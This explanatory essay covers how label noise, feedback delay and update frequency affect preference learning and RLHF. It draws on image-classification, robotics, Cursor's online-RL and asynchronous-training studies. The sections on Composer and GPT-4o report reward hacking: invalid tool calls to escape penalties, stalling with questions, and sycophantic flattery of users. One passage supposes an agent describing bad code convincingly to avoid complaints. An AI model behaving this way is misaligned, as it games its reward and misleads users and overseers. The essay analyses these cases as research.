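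On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy with 10 random labels for each clean one. On ImageNet, which has many more classes, an 18-layer network trained with five random labels for each clean one had the right class among its five best guesses 70% of the time. These are old networks and the accuracies are well below current standards, but the noise was extreme.

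The results depended on having enough clean labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Including the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The 1/(1 − q)² rule predicts a factor of 21.5, which is surprisingly close for a rule derived from two-way choices between similar answers. Accuracy fell steeply when there were fewer clean labels than required, and adding more than that made little difference.

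Rolnick and colleagues compared batch sizes from 32 to 256 on MNIST and found that larger batches made the networks more robust to random labels. Their explanation is that random labels push the weights in different directions, so their effects largely cancel within a batch, while the effects of correct labels add up. They also simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the loss. Accuracy then did not fall as the noise increased, because the noise made the useful part of each step smaller without changing its direction.

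A lower learning rate, which makes each step smaller, also worked better as noise increased. On CIFAR-10, the best rate for clean labels made training unstable on noisy ones. With smaller steps, the network trains on more labels before its weights move far, so it averages over many labels across several steps, as a larger batch does in one step.

### Why two-way choices are harder

On MNIST, a classifier could learn from data in which almost 90% of the labels were wrong. Wrong labels on a ten-class task are spread over nine classes, so the right class can be the most common label with only 11% of the total. In a two-way choice, every error supports the same wrong answer, so the right one needs more than half of the labels. A preference dataset with 90% wrong labels would therefore teach a reward model the opposite of what people want.

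With 100 random labels for each clean one, a digit's correct class gets 11 labels for every 10 that go to any particular wrong class. In a choice between two answers, the better answer gets 51 labels for every 50 that go to the worse one. Distinguishing the correct class from any one wrong class takes about a fifth as many labels as identifying the better answer, because most of the random labels go to the other eight classes and don't affect the comparison.

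Spreading also explains a result from Rolnick and colleagues, who used 20 noisy labels for each clean one and increasingly concentrated the errors on particular wrong classes. Accuracy stayed close to the level for evenly spread errors until one wrong label was almost as common as the right one.

Nearly everyone would also agree that a 7 is a 7, so each clean digit label is strong evidence. But honest annotators often split 60 to 40 when comparing two answers, and noise makes that small majority even smaller. The digits also stay the same during training, whereas a developer who needs 25 times as many preference labels may have to collect them while the policy changes a lot.

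### Memorising the noise

These calculations assume that a network averages its labels, but a large network can memorise them instead. On the first pass through a dataset, each label is new, and the network can predict it only from what it has learned from other labels. On later passes, the network can lower its loss further by memorising individual labels, including the random ones. This may be why Liang and colleagues' policy got worse with repeated passes over data in which some labels were flipped.

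In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, memorisation was harder because the same image usually appeared many times with contradictory labels. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so nothing contradicts a mistake directly. But Rolnick and colleagues found almost the same accuracy in a smaller test where each random label came with a different image, so repetition does not fully explain the robustness.

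A developer can detect memorisation by checking how well a reward model fits its own training labels. If ε is 0.4, a perfect reward model would agree with only 60% of them. A model that agrees with 90% has memorised individual labels, about four in ten of which are wrong.

According to earlier research, networks tend to learn general patterns before they fit the noise, and *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) bases a filtering method on this tendency. Early stopping also uses it, with the developer measuring accuracy on held-out labels during training and stopping when accuracy no longer rises. This limits memorisation but cannot supply information that the labels lack.

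The held-out labels are usually noisy too. If a reward model truly picks the better answer with probability $a$, its measured accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-q)\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random errors leave the order of two versions unchanged on average but bring their scores closer together. At q = 0.8, an improvement from 70% to 75% appears as one from 54% to 55%. With 1,000 held-out labels, each score has a standard error of 1.6 points. Chance could easily hide the improvement, and the developer might stop at the wrong time.

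### Simulated robots with unreliable teachers

Image classifiers only have to find a pattern in a fixed dataset. Agents that learn from preferences also use the pattern to decide what to do next, and researchers have found them much less tolerant of label errors. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots to walk, press a button and sweep an object into a hole. A program acted as the teacher, preferring whichever of two short clips had the higher total true reward.

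The researchers then tested teachers with different faults. One reversed 10% of its choices at random. Another chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so it erred mostly on close pairs. Both learning methods they tested worked fairly well when the labels were correct but often did poorly with these two teachers. Label smoothing helped only slightly.

A 10% flip rate does more damage than the loss of information alone should cause, since the rule implies that it requires only 1.6 times as many labels. Feedback between the reward model and the policy may explain the rest. The walking tasks used no more than 2,000 labels, so an early reward model could easily be wrong. The policy then learns poor behaviour from it, and the teacher sees that behaviour in the next clips. PEBBLE, the stronger of the two methods, also recalculates the reward for all of the robot's past experience whenever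 the reward model changes, so one bad update affects everything the policy trains on until the next update.

Lee and colleagues also varied when PEBBLE received its labels. They kept the total number of labels fixed and compared giving the same number in each session with giving more early or more late. Neither uneven schedule improved performance much on most tasks. The teacher in this test made no mistakes, so the result may not apply to noisy labels.

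In *RIME*, the flip rate went up to 30%, so 60% of the labels were effectively random. Cheng and colleagues added two main features to PEBBLE. Their program sets aside labels that disagree too strongly with the reward model, and reverses any label that the reward model gives less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The threshold for setting labels aside is lenient at first, because the policy's changing behaviour can make correct labels look surprising. The program also trains the reward model before the first labels arrive, using a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the model does not start from random weights.

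The table gives the method's average results. The walking tasks use the true reward, and the other two use the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | Labels | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.3, more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 (twice as many) |
| Four-legged walking | 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 (twice as many) |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% (twice as many) |
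| Hammering a nail | 20,000 | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% | 58.5% (four times as many) |

Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 halves the factor 1 − 2ε, from 0.8 to 0.4, so the rule predicts that the robot needs four times as many labels. Doubling the labels recovered part of the loss on three tasks, and quadrupling them on the hammer task more than made up for the loss. These results agree only loosely with the rule, because filtering changes how many labels the method needs and the hammer results varied by about 40 points between runs.

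Ordinary PEBBLE did much worse than the filtered version at ε = 0.3, succeeding on 22% of button presses with 20,000 labels. Dropping up to 30% of the labels, those with the highest losses, raised this to 74%, close to the more elaborate method's 80%. Removing suspicious labels seems to matter more here than the exact rule for choosing them.

Methods that extract more from each label were often more sensitive to label errors. SURF extends PEBBLE by generating extra training data from existing labels. Its reward on two-legged walking averaged 211 across five error rates, compared with 692 for PEBBLE. Generating data from a mistaken label probably spreads the mistake.

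Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to judge clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted an expert's reward formula. The filtered method still learned consecutive backflips from 100 labels, and PEBBLE did much worse.

If those contradictions were random, the 100 labels would be about as informative on near-ties as four clean ones, which seems far too few to teach a backflip. The students may have been right about the clear cases and wrong mainly about close ones. They may also have judged backflips by standards that the formula leaves out, in which case some of the 40% were not errors. The experiment is better evidence that a robot can learn from untrained people than that it can learn from labels that are 80% random.

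### Weak supervisors and a different use for their labels

Annotators also make mistakes when a task is too hard for them. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated this by having small language models supervise larger ones on mathematics, database queries and general instructions. A small model wrote example answers, many of them wrong, and the larger model learned to imitate them. Another small model then compared pairs of the larger model's answers, and the researchers trained the larger model on those choices with several rounds of DPO.

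The larger model became better than the small one whose answers it imitated, but DPO then improved it little or not at all. DPO did help when the comparisons were perfectly reliable, so unreliable comparisons were at least part of the reason. The KL penalty made the problem hard to fix, because a weak penalty let the policy overoptimise the mistaken preferences and a strong one stopped it from unlearning the errors it had learned by imitation.

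Ye and colleagues propose using the same comparisons to repair the example answers instead. Each round of their method, iterative label refinement, has five steps.

1. Split the example answers into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it did not train on.
3. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the existing one.
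4. Replace the existing answer where the annotator prefers the new one, up to 15% of the dataset, starting with the most confident choices.
5. Train a fresh model on the repaired dataset.

The table shows accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems when a two-billion-parameter model supervised one with seven billion.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
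| DPO with label smoothing | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Extra rounds made DPO worse but improved refinement, at least until the third round. Refinement probably benefits partly from retraining from scratch, as in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, because each new model starts without its predecessor's errors. A mistaken comparison can also do less damage in refinement, since it leaves or inserts one bad example among thousands. Replacing answers without using comparisons lowered performance on every task, so the comparisons were still necessary.

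The researchers had already helped DPO in this test by giving it only the 15% of comparisons about which the small model was most confident, which raised its first-round accuracy from 32% to 36%. Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, got a less accurate reward model when they dropped low-confidence human labels. Whether to discard doubtful labels seems to depend on how well the annotator's confidence predicts its mistakes.

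Ye and colleagues write that refinement improves the dataset as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time. Whether it improves also depends on how good the new answers are. Suppose that, among prompts where exactly one of the two answers is right, the new answer is right in a share $g$. Before the comparison, a share 1 − $g$ of the existing answers is right. If the annotator's error rate is ε, the share afterwards is 1 − ε, so the dataset improves only if ε is below $g$. With ε = 0.4, refinement helps if the new answers are right in 60% of these cases and does harm if they are right in 30%. As the dataset improves, $g$ is likely to fall, which could explain why progress stopped after the third round.

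The researchers repeated the comparison with people, who had one to two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two answers. Refinement again improved a 70-billion-parameter model more than DPO did over two rounds. But the results resembled those from simulations with poor examples and reliable comparisons, so people apparently found comparing answers fairly easy even in a hurry. The study also did not test PPO with a separate reward model, which can pool evidence from many labels before the policy uses it.

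Random error alone probably does not explain why DPO failed, since OpenAI's 2019 model for positive continuations learned well from labels that may have been mostly random. Ye and colleagues argue that the small models' mistakes are systematic, because they come from faulty reasoning. Robust DPO, which corrects for random flips, did no better than ordinary DPO in this test.

### Errors that more labels cannot remove

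Suppose people would prefer an accurate answer to a longer, less accurate one 60% of the time if they checked the facts, but choose it only 45% of the time when they are in a hurry. An estimate based on 100 labels from people in a hurry would be 45%, give or take 5 points. Collecting 10,000 labels would narrow the margin to half a point but leave the estimate near 45%.

Adding random labels to these hurried ones makes the bias harder to see but no less important. If 80% of the labels are random, the share that favours the accurate answer rises from 45% to 49%. A developer can overcome the noise by collecting 25 times as many labels, but this recovers the preference for length as precisely as everything else.

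Some systematic errors do little harm because they rarely change which option wins. Lee and colleagues included a short-sighted teacher that gives most weight to the end of a clip: a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last. In *RIME*, this teacher lowered PEBBLE's reward on two-legged walking from 877 to 763, while the filtered method scored about the same as with a perfect teacher. A robot walking well at the end of a clip was usually walking well earlier, so judging the end is a reasonable substitute for judging the whole clip.

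Differences between raters can look like noise. Suppose 60% of raters prefer short answers, 40% prefer detailed ones, and all of them label honestly. Then 60% of the labels will favour short answers. The share would also be 60% if every rater preferred short answers but 80% of the labels were coin flips. With one label per rater, a developer cannot tell these situations apart, and robust DPO with ε set to 0.4 would treat the honest labels favouring detailed answers as errors.

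Asking the same people the same question twice would distinguish random labels from real differences in taste. Users with settled but different tastes would repeat their choices, whereas labels that are 80% random would match only 52% of the time. If the differences are real, the developer still has to decide whether to follow the majority or train the policy to give different users different answers, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not settle that choice.

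## A code assistant updated every few hours from user reactions

Label noise is expensive for a developer who pays for every label, because a dataset with 80% random labels has to be 25 times as large to compensate. Noise matters less to a company whose users already react to its model all day. Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, trains two of its models on such reactions and can release new versions several times a day. The results are Cursor's own claims, and its posts don't give sample sizes or margins of error.

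### Tab and the decision to stay silent

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

These reactions are not quite preference labels, because the user sees one suggestion and never chooses between two. Cursor turns each reaction into a reward directly, without a reward model. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

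$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 25%, so a policy that maximises the reward shows only suggestions above that threshold. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other places in the code.

Random errors can bias what the model learns from a reward like this. Suppose 10% of reactions are misleading, because users accept a suggestion by accident or type out the suggested code by hand. The visible acceptance rate is then $0.1 + 0.8p$, which reaches the 25% threshold when the true rate $p$ is only 19%. The model would learn to show suggestions that it should withhold, however many reactions Cursor collected. Comparisons between two answers avoid this problem because their threshold is 50%, and random flips leave a rate of 50% unchanged.

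To update the policy, Cursor uses a standard formula for the direction in which the average reward $J$ rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\; R(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is what the model does and $R$ is the reward. Training makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The average must be taken over actions from the current policy $\pi_\theta$. After an update, earlier suggestions come from a policy slightly different from the current one, so Cursor releases the new version and collects fresh reactions to it. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours. Between 25 and 33 million requests arrive in that time, but many produce no suggestion, and Jain does not state how many reactions go into an update.

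Jain reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative, users accept about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The model seems to have improved mainly by withholding suggestions that users would have rejected, which the reward encouraged. Cursor did not compare this model with one that learned from the same reactions in longer cycles, so the contribution of the two-hour cycle is unknown.

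### Composer and its five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands on a user's behalf. Developers mostly train such models in simulated coding environments, but users are much harder to simulate than computers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor also trains Composer on real use. Each training cycle has five steps.

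1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users.

A cycle takes about five hours, so users can get four or five new versions in a day. Composer's updates are still rare relative to the amount of data, because each averages over vastly more than the 64 labels per update in Google DeepMind's simulation.

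Cursor evaluated the method with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not report the starting values for these measures or how many cycles the improvement took. The largest change was in speed, which may matter to users but is little evidence that the code got better.

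### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer also learned to exploit faults in its rewards. To read a file or run a command, the model has to write a tool call in a set format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so those examples earned no reward and no penalty. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail.

The arithmetic is the same as for Tab. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. Attempting a task with a 30% chance of success then has an average reward of −0.4, whereas a broken call gets 0. Cursor wanted Tab to make no suggestion when success was unlikely, but it had accidentally given Composer the same option. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

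The other fault was that Composer could avoid a penalty by asking the user a question instead of making a risky edit, because part of its reward depended on the code it changed. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave the model no incentive to stop asking. Composer's editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in real use than in a simulation, because users who need working code may reject code that would pass a benchmark. This is plausible, but in both cases Cursor's staff had to repair the reward. New reactions scored in the same way would have contained the same systematic error, and more update cycles would only have taught the model to exploit it more thoroughly.

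### Fresh data and large batches

Jackson and colleagues say that learning from users requires large batches of data that are on-policy or nearly so. Old data make training harder and increase the risk of overoptimisation, and the batches should be large because the objective is noisy even with on-policy data. Shorter cycles keep the data closer to on-policy but leave less time to collect a large batch. Cursor has enough traffic to collect large batches in short cycles. A service with a thousandth of the traffic would need 5,000 hours, or about seven months, to collect as much data as Composer gets in five hours.

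However, staleness depends on how many updates the model has had since the data were collected, not on how many hours have passed. If Cursor made one update per cycle, the data would be on-policy whether the cycle lasted five hours or a month. The data become stale only if the training program makes several updates before users see a new version. Cursor does not disclose how many updates it makes per cycle, but other researchers have tested how stale data can get before training suffers.

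### Delaying new outputs when a reward model gives the scores

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts and varied the delay between generating summaries and learning from them. They generated $N$ batches of 512 summaries with the policy, then updated it $N$ times, once on each batch. With $N = 64$, the last update used summaries from a policy that was 63 updates old. The rewards came from a fixed reward model trained on a gold model's preference labels, so nobody gave new feedback during training.

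With PPO, the win rate was highest at $N = 1$, almost as high at $N = 2$, and lower with longer delays. Stale data seemed mostly to slow PPO down, since every run followed roughly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence and the delayed runs had not got as far along it. Online DPO samples two answers from the policy, ranks them with the reward model and applies the DPO loss. It was more robust to delay, and was the only method that still learned reasonably well at $N = 64$. Larger policies also tolerated delay better, but larger reward models did not help.

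Training on answers that were one update old did not measurably lower a chatbot's win rate in an experiment by Noukhovitch and colleagues. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with online DPO, once with new answers for every update and once with answers the model had generated one update earlier. Both versions had a win rate of 57.2% against human-written answers, and the delayed run took 38% less time because the computers could generate answers and train simultaneously. GPT-4o supplied the preference labels for the reward model and also judged the results, so both versions may share its biases.

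*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), tested the delay with two kinds of reward. For general instructions, an existing reward model scored the answers. For mathematics, the rewards were verifiable, meaning that a program checked the final answer against the known solution. The following results are for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO.

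| Updates before the answers come from a newer policy | Accuracy on Math500, verifiable reward | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| 5 | Not tested | 78.7% |
| 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| 100 | 58.9% | Training too unstable |
| Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |

GPT-4 judged the answers for the win rates, which are corrected for answer length. Delays of five and ten updates made little difference with the reward model, as did a delay of ten in mathematics. Never renewing the answers was clearly worse in both tasks. With a delay of 100 updates, mathematics training still worked but training with the reward model did not. The kind of reward may not explain this difference, because the two tasks also had different training settings. The instruction task had only 1,000 prompts, and 100 updates went through all of them about three times.

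These results support Cursor's view that a model should learn from reactions to recent versions, but they do not show that every update needs new data. They also do not show the effect of noise in human feedback, since the reward models gave consistent scores and the mathematics checker was nearly always right.

### Staleness and the size of each update

The tolerable delay depends on how far each update moves the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the delay and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They trained on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, using GRPO, a relative of PPO that generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows how many updates their Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, completed before their rewards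 suddenly collapsed.

| Updates between new versions of the answering policy | Learning rate 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Let $S$ be the number of updates between new versions and $\eta$ the learning rate. Every run with $S\eta$ of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run with 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. $S\eta$ roughly measures how far the policy can move before it starts generating answers with its new weights. A developer who doubles $S$ therefore has to halve $\eta$ to keep the product the same.

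The runs that collapsed did so when the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate reached 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, regardless of the delay. Lowering the learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it. With a delay of 32 and the lowest learning rate in the table, a developer who stopped checking after 200 updates would have thought the run was safe. With a slightly lower rate, 0.8 × 10⁻⁷, the larger model was still stable after about 1,400 updates.

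If the same limit applied to Cursor, it would be a stronger reason for short cycles than fresh data alone. The policy could move only so far between releases, however long the cycle, so a five-hour cycle would allow about 34 times as much movement in a week as a weekly one. But this is an extrapolation from experiments with small models, correct rewards and mostly one run per setting.

Collapse may also come sooner with longer delays. In a similar test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, observed collapses after about 220, 150 and 130 updates when the answers were 8, 16 and 32 updates old, respectively. A run without delay stayed stable. This conflicts with the constant timing that Song and colleagues found. However, Song and colleagues used a different model and a delay that returned to zero at each new version, and they measured timing coarsely, recording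 collapses only when a new version took over.

Xu, Su and colleagues traced the problem to the direction of the updates. Successive gradients were almost unrelated when the answers were fresh, but often pointed the same way when the answers were stale. This happened because training kept correcting faults that earlier updates had already reduced, or reinforcing the same successes, so the policy overshot. Their remedy shrinks the part of each gradient that repeats the previous one.

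Staleness can also make noise worse. A common correction for old outputs is importance weighting, which Ackermann and colleagues applied to old labels. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that with very stale data a few outputs get such large weights that they dominate the update. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

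For 100 outputs with equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one output has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, it falls to about 4, and a single misleading reaction to the heavily weighted output could determine the update. Huang, Zhang and colleagues reduce the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and report stable training on mathematics and general reasoning tasks with data up to 128 updates old. Cursor's two requirements are connected because a large batch of stale reactions may average out no more noise than a small batch of fresh ones.

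Data can also age while waiting to be processed. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, found that finished answers piled up in a queue when a system generated them faster than it could train on them. Allowing older answers into training slowed early learning, most clearly when answers could be up to eight updates old. Removing surplus answers from the queue, starting with the stalest, let the model match the results of training without delay while using 47% less GPU time. This study also used verifiable rewards. A company with more user reactions than it can use could do better by discarding the older ones than by working through the backlog.

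A different training method can make long delays safer. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) increased the delay from 8 to 128 updates on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell with GRPO but held steady with their method, which compares answers to the same prompt without weighting them by the change in the policy. How often a system needs new outputs therefore depends partly on its algorithm, and Cursor's formula for Tab assumes on-policy data.

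### How many comparisons it takes to confirm an update

Noise also limits how short a cycle can be if a developer wants to confirm each update before making the next one. Suppose a new version would win 52% of comparisons with the old one. To measure this to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the developer needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}400$$

If the flip rate ε is 0.25, the visible win rate is only 51%. The margin of error then has to be 1 point instead of 2, which requires about 9,600 comparisons. Gathering that many would take more than two weeks at the 4,400 labels a week that Anthropic collected in 2022.

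Even with this many comparisons, a true improvement has only an even chance of passing the test, because the margin of error includes 50% if the measured rate comes out slightly below the true one. For an 80% chance of confirming the improvement, the developer needs about 4,900 comparisons without flips and 19,600 with them.

Shorter cycles make confirmation harder for two reasons, since each update brings a smaller improvement and the developer has less time to collect comparisons. Suppose the win rate over the previous release grows by $g$ per hour and $\lambda$ comparisons arrive per hour. The shortest cycle $T$ in which the developer can confirm each update by the simpler standard is

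$$T = \left(\frac{1.96^2}{4\,\lambda\, g^2 (1-2\varepsilon)^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

With 480 comparisons an hour and an improvement of 0.4 points an hour, the results are as follows.

| Flip rate ε | Visible win rate after 5 hours | Comparisons needed to confirm it | Shortest cycle that confirms each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 2,400 | 5 hours |
| 0.25 | 51% | 9,600 | 8 hours |
| 0.40 | 50.4% | 60,000 | 15 hours |

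The cycle lengthens much less than the number of comparisons because a longer cycle also produces a larger improvement, which is easier to detect. If the developer instead halves the five-hour cycle, with no label noise, the improvement falls to 1 point. Confirming it takes 9,600 comparisons, eight times the 1,200 that arrive.

Cursor's A/B measures are harder to confirm than direct comparisons, because each user sees only one version. If 80% of edits had stayed in the codebase before, an increase of 2.28% would be 1.8 percentage points, and Cursor would need about 3,700 edits in each group for a margin of error that small. If 10% of interactions had led to a dissatisfied message, a fall of 3.13% would be 0.3 points, and each group would need about 71,000 interactions. Reactions from the same user are also likely to be similar, which would increase both required sample sizes.

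A developer can still release updates without confirming that each one is an improvement. Training works if the updates are right on average, since random errors tend to cancel out from one cycle to the next. Cursor's regression tests suit this approach because they check for large failures and don't have to prove a small gain. A separate A/B test can then compare the latest version with one from a week or a month earlier, when the total improvement is large enough to measure. Until someone runs that longer comparison, however, many small harmful changes in the same direction may pass every test.

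### When user ratings reward flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and soon withdrew it because the model had begun to flatter users. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made the answers overly supportive and insincere.

According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considers these ratings generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it suspected that the combination of these changes had caused the flattery. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".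 By OpenAI's account, the ratings were therefore one contributing cause, but the company published no experiment that separated their effect from that of the other changes.

OpenAI had enough data, but more ratings do not remove a systematic error such as a tendency to reward agreement. The calculations for random flips hold only if users prefer the correct answer more than half the time, which is not the case in conversations where they prefer flattery to an honest answer.

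The tests before release had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and their use of the product. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the positive results from users persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. A larger A/B test would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong decision, because users were rating the same quality that user ratings had helped train into the model. The testers' impressions were few and informal, but they did not depend on whether an answer had pleased the user.

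In response, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Cursor already has one such measure, whether an edit stays in the codebase, because an edit that stays has usually survived some further work on the code. Cursor also counts dissatisfied messages, which are closer to a thumbs-down. Composer could lower that count by writing better code, or by describing bad code so convincingly that users do not complain until later.

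Delayed measures take longer to collect, which also limits how short the cycle can be. In March 2026, Composer's users typically responded within an hour of a suggested edit, so a five-hour cycle could include their reactions. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for several hours at a time in future. Feedback would then arrive less often, but each response would concern a finished piece of work, which they expect to be a clearer signal than a reaction to a single edit.

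## Why frequent noisy feedback affects people and gradient-trained models differently

Students who managed stock did worse when they received reports every day, whereas Google DeepMind's simulated policy learned well when it was updated after every 64 noisy comparisons. How much the learner changes in response to each new observation can explain both results. A small model of this effect also predicts when a gradient-trained learner will do worse with frequent feedback, as the students did.

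### Moving part of the way towards each observation

Suppose a learner estimates a fixed number, such as average demand, from observations that scatter around it with variance σ². (Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, not the logistic function.) After each observation $x_t$, the learner moves its estimate $m$ a fixed fraction α of the way towards it:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \alpha\,(x_t - m_{t-1})$$

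Psychologists call this a delta rule, and engineers call the result an exponentially weighted moving average. Roberts introduced this average to quality control in 1959, according to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. It is a form of recency weighting, because the latest observation has weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), and so on.

Each update keeps 1 − α of the old error and adds α of the new noise. Once the error variance $v$ has stopped changing, it must satisfy

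$$v = (1-\alpha)^2 v + \alpha^2\sigma^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{\alpha\,\sigma^2}{2-\alpha}$$

With α = 0.5, the variance stays at σ²/3 however many observations arrive. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, a software manual, gives α = 2/(w + 1) as the fraction that makes the estimate as noisy as a plain average of the last $w$ observations. A learner that moves halfway toward each new observation therefore has an estimate as noisy as an average of only the last three.

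If the learner waits for the mean of $k$ observations before each update, the noise variance falls to σ²/k and the lasting error to

$$v = \frac{\alpha\,\sigma^2}{k\,(2-\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and k = 6, the variance is σ²/18, a sixth of the earlier figure. If a learner weights all $n$ observations equally, the variance of its average is σ²/n, whether the observations arrive one at a time or in batches of six.

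Waiting therefore helps the learner that overreacts, but reacting less to each observation would also help. A learner that updates after every observation with α = 2/19 (about 0.105) also reaches σ²/18.

### Less frequent updates can help or hurt

A learner that takes small steps is instead slow to correct a bad starting estimate. The table gives each learner's typical error (root mean square) after 60 observations when its starting estimate is wrong by 3σ.

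| Learner | Updates after every observation | Updates after every sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Moves half of the way (α = 0.5) | 0.58σ | 0.24σ |
| Moves a tenth of the way (α = 0.1) | 0.23σ | 1.05σ |
| Averages all observations | 0.13σ | 0.13σ |

Updating less often more than halves the first learner's error but more than quadruples the second's. With α = 0.1, 35% of the starting error remains after ten updates and almost none after 60. The third learner's result doesn't depend on its first guess or on whether the data are grouped.

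The comparison keeps α the same at both frequencies. A developer who waits for six observations can raise α from 0.1 to 0.48, which gives the same lasting error as updating after every observation with α at 0.1 and still corrects the starting error in time. Developers therefore have to choose the update interval and step size together, and an experiment that changes only the interval may mainly detect the effect of a badly chosen step size.

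### When the target moves

Now suppose the true value rises by δ with each observation. An estimate that follows it eventually trails by a constant lag $L$. If the learner updates after every observation with α = 0.5, the gap grows to L + δ before each update, and the update halves it. So L = (L + δ)/2, which gives L = δ.

If it waits for six observations, the gap grows by 6δ between updates. The mean of the six is also out of date, by 2.5δ on average. Just after an update the lag is therefore

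$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(L + 6\delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2.5\,\delta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad L = 8.5\,\delta$$

The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the lag, which is σ²/3 + δ² for the learner that updates every time and σ²/18 + 72.25δ² for the one that waits. Waiting gives a lower error only while δ is below about 0.06σ. The waiting learner's lag grows to 13.5δ before its next update, and averaging the error over the whole interval lowers the limit to about 0.05σ.

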